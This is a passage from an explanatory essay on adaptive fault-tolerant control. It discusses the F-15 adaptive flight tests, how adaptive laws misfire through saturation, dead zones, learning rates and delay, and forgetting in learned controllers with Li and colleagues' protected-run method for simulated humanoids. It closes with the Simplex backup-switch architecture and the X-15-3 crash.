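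In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues write that adaptation showed potential to improve performance when the aircraft was less stable, but gave little or no improvement when a control surface failed. The adaptive system was also prone to pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections come too late and amplify the motion they are meant to stop.

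In a summary of the tests for NASA, Bosworth reports that the network's weights moved in the right direction and that real turbulence and sensor noise did not harm its learning, whereas noise had caused the MH-96 to adapt incorrectly. The only safety disengagements followed very aggressive commands from the pilot. Bosworth reports that adaptation to the frozen stabilator caused the tendency to oscillate, and suggests that the pilot and the network were adapting to each other. Each may have been responding to behavior that the other had already changed. Testing the network without a pilot would not reveal this problem.

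The F-15 flights show that a self-adjusting controller can safely fly a real aircraft with simulated damage, at least when a pilot can switch it off. They don't show that adaptation helps in general, because it did little for one of the two failures and introduced a new hazard.

### Adapting to the wrong error

An adaptive law can adjust the controller wrongly when it responds to a gust as if it were a fault, when a sensor is bad, or when the actuator can't carry out a command.

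Suppose the healthy leaning robot reaches a lean of 2.5. The original rule commands a push of 3, but the actuator can deliver only 1. If the adaptive law doesn't account for this limit and fully corrects its estimate after each step, it will estimate that the actuator has lost two thirds of its strength. The controller will then triple its commands, and at a small lean a tripled command leaves the robot leaning 2.4 times as far to the other side. Dydek and colleagues' controller avoids this mistake by calculating how much of the error comes from the actuator's limits and adapting only to the rest.

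Small errors can also do harm if they accumulate. Jayasinghe and colleagues warn that simple online corrections often drift or become unstable because they keep learning even when performance has not suffered. So besides limiting their correction, they use a dead zone, which stops it from learning from errors below a threshold.

A dead zone delays the response to a real fault. If random disturbances to the robot's lean have a standard deviation of 0.02, a threshold of 0.05 excludes almost 99% of them. Suppose the actuator falls to a tenth of its strength while the robot is leaning by 0.03. Without noise, the lean grows by 8% a step, and the law first responds to the seventh error, when the lean is 0.051. That is still far below the 0.5 at which recovery becomes impossible. The delay is worth accepting here, but it might not be for a plant whose errors grow faster.

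### Adapting too fast

Even an error that does come from a fault can cause instability if the controller reacts too strongly. Let $\delta_k$ be the error in the estimate of the actuator's strength at step $k$, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. Without noise, the adaptive law for the leaning robot gives

$$\delta_{k+1} = (1 - \eta)\,\delta_k$$

With $\eta = 0.5$ the error halves at each step, but with $\eta = 2.2$ it changes sign and grows by 20% each time. If the true strength is 0.1 and the first estimate is 1, the next estimate in the second case is −0.98, so the controller treats the actuator as reversed and pushes the robot in the direction it is already falling.

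No sensible engineer would choose a learning rate of 2.2, but a delay can make much lower rates unstable. If the law learns of each error $d$ steps late, the formula becomes

$$\delta_{k+1} = \delta_k - \eta\,\delta_{k-d}$$

The estimate settles only if the rate $\eta$ is below 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, about 0.62 with two steps and about 0.28 with five. A rate that worked well in a simulator with instant measurements can therefore fail on a robot with a slow sensor. A slower rate is safer against delay, but it uses more of the time available for recovery.

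Engineers have standard tools for calculating how much extra delay or gain a fixed linear controller can tolerate. These tools don't directly cover the period when an adaptive controller's parameters are still changing, which is when the robot is in most danger.

### How one recovery can erase another

A controller can also lose an old skill by correctly learning a new one when the two skills share parameters. Suppose a robot's correction is a weighted sum of two sensor signals, with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. A push from the left produces the signals $(1, 0)$ and requires a correction of $+1$. A push from the front right produces $(0.8, 0.6)$ and requires $-1$.

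The robot first learns to handle the push from the left, with weights $(1, 0)$. When it then meets the other push, the least-mean-squares law with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to $(-0.44, -1.08)$, which give exactly the right correction for the new push. But the correction for a push from the left is now −0.44 instead of +1, so the robot moves in the wrong direction.

The robot could have kept both skills, since the weights $(1, -3)$ give the right correction in each case. It forgot the first one because the update used only the latest push. Practising both in turn would have led it to those weights. A large neural network has many more parameters, but it can still forget in this way wherever skills overlap.

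Engineers often mix recordings of old successes into the new training data. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026) argues that this reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate it. Each update to shared parameters slightly changes every trajectory, and nobody has a list of the changes, so engineers have to repeat all their tests.

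Storing each recovery as a separate, frozen skill avoids that problem, but some rule then has to decide which skill acts. A new skill's rule may fire in a situation that an old skill already handled well, leaving the old skill intact but unused.

### Admitting a new skill only if old successes stay the same

Li and colleagues therefore restrict when a new skill may act. They start with a frozen controller that makes a simulated humanoid follow a recorded human motion, and they add short corrections for pushes that knock it off course. Each correction lasts about 0.4 seconds. An update has five steps:

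1. They push the humanoid harder until the current controller fails, and record the runs in which it succeeded.
2. They search for a correction that recovers from the failure, and keep the one that also works for the most similar pushes.
3. They fit an entry rule, which decides from the robot's observations when the new skill takes over. It must accept the moments at which the successful corrections began and reject every state in the stored successful runs.
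4. They run the whole controller with the entry rule making its own decisions. The new recoveries must work, and every protected run must come out exactly as before.
5. If the skill passes, they admit it and add its successes to the protected runs. If it fails, they discard it.

The entry rule is a linear classifier. It scores each moment with a weighted sum of the observations and fires when the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold lies midway between the highest score in the protected runs and the lowest score among the moments the rule should accept. If no gap separates the two groups, the skill is rejected.

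The proof that this preserves old behaviour goes step by step through a recorded run. The old and new controllers start in the same state. If they are in the same state at some step, the old parts compute the same outputs, and the new skill stays inactive because its entry rule rejects that state. Both controllers send the same command, so the simulator moves both humanoids to the same next state. The same argument applies at every later step, so the runs match to the end.

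This proof holds only if identical conditions produce identical results. A slightly different footfall would take a physical robot off the recorded path, and the entry rule might fire in a state close to a recorded one but not on the list. Engineers could add a margin around each recorded state, though the guarantee would then depend on how much the runs vary.

### What the restriction gained and what it prevented

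Li and colleagues tested the method on two simulated humanoids, CMU and G1, with two motions each. After two updates per motion, they tried 48 held-out pushes on each motion, 192 in total. The table counts successful runs. "Unrestricted" means they refitted the entry rules without the protected runs but kept the same skills.

| Humanoid and motion | Original controller | After two updates | Unrestricted | Protected runs completed when unrestricted |
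|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU, first motion | 5 of 48 | 33 | 46 | 22 of 22 |
| CMU, second motion | 22 of 48 | 38 | 42 | 19 of 21 |
| G1, dance | 20 of 48 | 33 | 35 | 23 of 23 |
| G1, lunge | 13 of 48 | 18 | 21 | 11 of 17 |
| All | 60 of 192 | 122 | 144 | 75 of 83 |

On these 192 pushes, the two updates added 62 recoveries and lost none of the original controller's successes. The guarantee did not ensure this, because it covers only the protected runs and these pushes were not among them. However, the pushes differed only slightly in timing, strength and direction from those at which the original controller had started to fail, so the result may not hold for very different events.

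Removing the restriction recovered 33 more pushes but lost 11 others, for a net gain of 22. It also stopped eight of the 83 protected runs from completing, and 46 were no longer identical. Overall, the unrestricted controllers still had 14 more successes. For the lunge, however, the restriction saved more runs than it lost. An owner who only wants the most successful runs might therefore drop the restriction, but one who has already certified the protected behaviour would probably keep it.

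Li and colleagues also tried a milder restriction, excluding only the protected runs that had changed on replay and adding more until every protected run matched again. This still excluded 53% to 84% of the original states and regained none of the lost recoveries. The runs that could safely be left out of the exclusion were those in which the new skill had never tried to act, so leaving them out made no difference. Li and colleagues think a better rule for choosing between skills could allow recovery from more pushes without weakening the guarantee.

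Forgetting was a small problem in these experiments. When Li and colleagues used the newest skill every time any entry rule fired, the controllers succeeded on 117 pushes, only five fewer than with both skills. The difference was small partly because there were only two skills, and the newer one often worked in both situations. A single network that learns one recovery after another could forget much more, but these experiments did not test that.

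The method was also less reliable than the totals suggest. On the G1 dance, the first update broke one run that the original controller had completed, and the second update repaired it. This failed the researchers' original standard, which allowed no broken runs at any stage, so they later relaxed it to allow two. In two repetitions with the dance, only the first update succeeded. The second could target only pushes that both the original and the current controller failed, so it couldn't target damage caused by the first.

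Longer sequences may be harder, because each success adds more states that future skills must avoid. The updates also happen between runs, in a simulator that can be reset, and the humanoid's body never changes. If a robot loses a leg, its recorded successes come from a body it no longer has, so reproducing them is of little use. The method therefore protects old skills while an undamaged robot learns to handle new pushes, but it doesn't solve adaptation to a lasting fault.

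### A simple controller that can take over

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), lets engineers change a complex controller but limits what that controller can do. It combines the complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, with a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. A switch allows an action the complex controller proposes if the backup could still bring the plant to safety afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

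For the leaning robot, suppose gusts add at most 0.1 to the lean at each step. The backup uses the original rule, $u = -1.2x$, up to the limit of 1. With a healthy actuator it can recover from any lean below 4.5, so the switch allows a command only if

$$|1.2\,x + u| + 0.1 < 4.5$$

At a lean of 3, the switch lets the learned controller apply a push of 0.5 in the direction of the lean, because the next lean will be at most 4.2. A push of 1 could bring the lean to 4.7, so the switch rejects that command. The backup then pushes back with full effort, and the next lean is at most 2.7. The switch's decision doesn't depend on why the learned controller produced the command or how the controller has changed since its last test.

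Simplex is a compromise between prevention and repair. The learned controller can try new gaits, adapt to a weak motor or make mistakes, while a robust controller keeps the robot in states from which it can recover. This protects the robot's safety but not its skills. It could forget how to climb stairs without triggering the switch to the robust controller, as long as it stayed standing. Li and colleagues' restriction preserves recorded skills but doesn't certify that the robot is safe in other states.

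For the switch to work, the designer needs a model of the plant and must know the limits of its actuators, the largest disturbance and the longest delay before the backup takes effect. She also needs sensors that still measure the state correctly when something has gone wrong. Together these assumptions form an uncertainty set.

A fault outside that set can make the switch fail as well as the controller. If the robot's actuator falls to a tenth of its strength, the robot can't recover from a lean of 1, but the switch is still set to count any lean below 4.5 as safe. To cover this fault in advance, the designer would have to make the backup take over before the lean reached 0.5, even without gusts. The learned controller would then have about a tenth of its former range. With gusts of 0.1, there would be no safe region, because one gust could cancel a full push.

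Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex (2020) adds a way to retrain the learned controller after the backup takes over and then return control to the retrained controller. The method still relies on a backup that works under the present conditions.

X-15-3 had a manual version of this arrangement. Adams could disengage the adaptive system, and the fixed-gain system in the other two aircraft was an obvious candidate for a backup. But the decision to switch was left to Adams, who had a very high workload and had just come out of a spin. An automatic switch would have had to detect the oscillation and act before the loads broke the aircraft, within 17 seconds and probably much sooner. The switch's designers could have prepared it for that failure, because the MH-96 was already known to oscillate near maximum gain.
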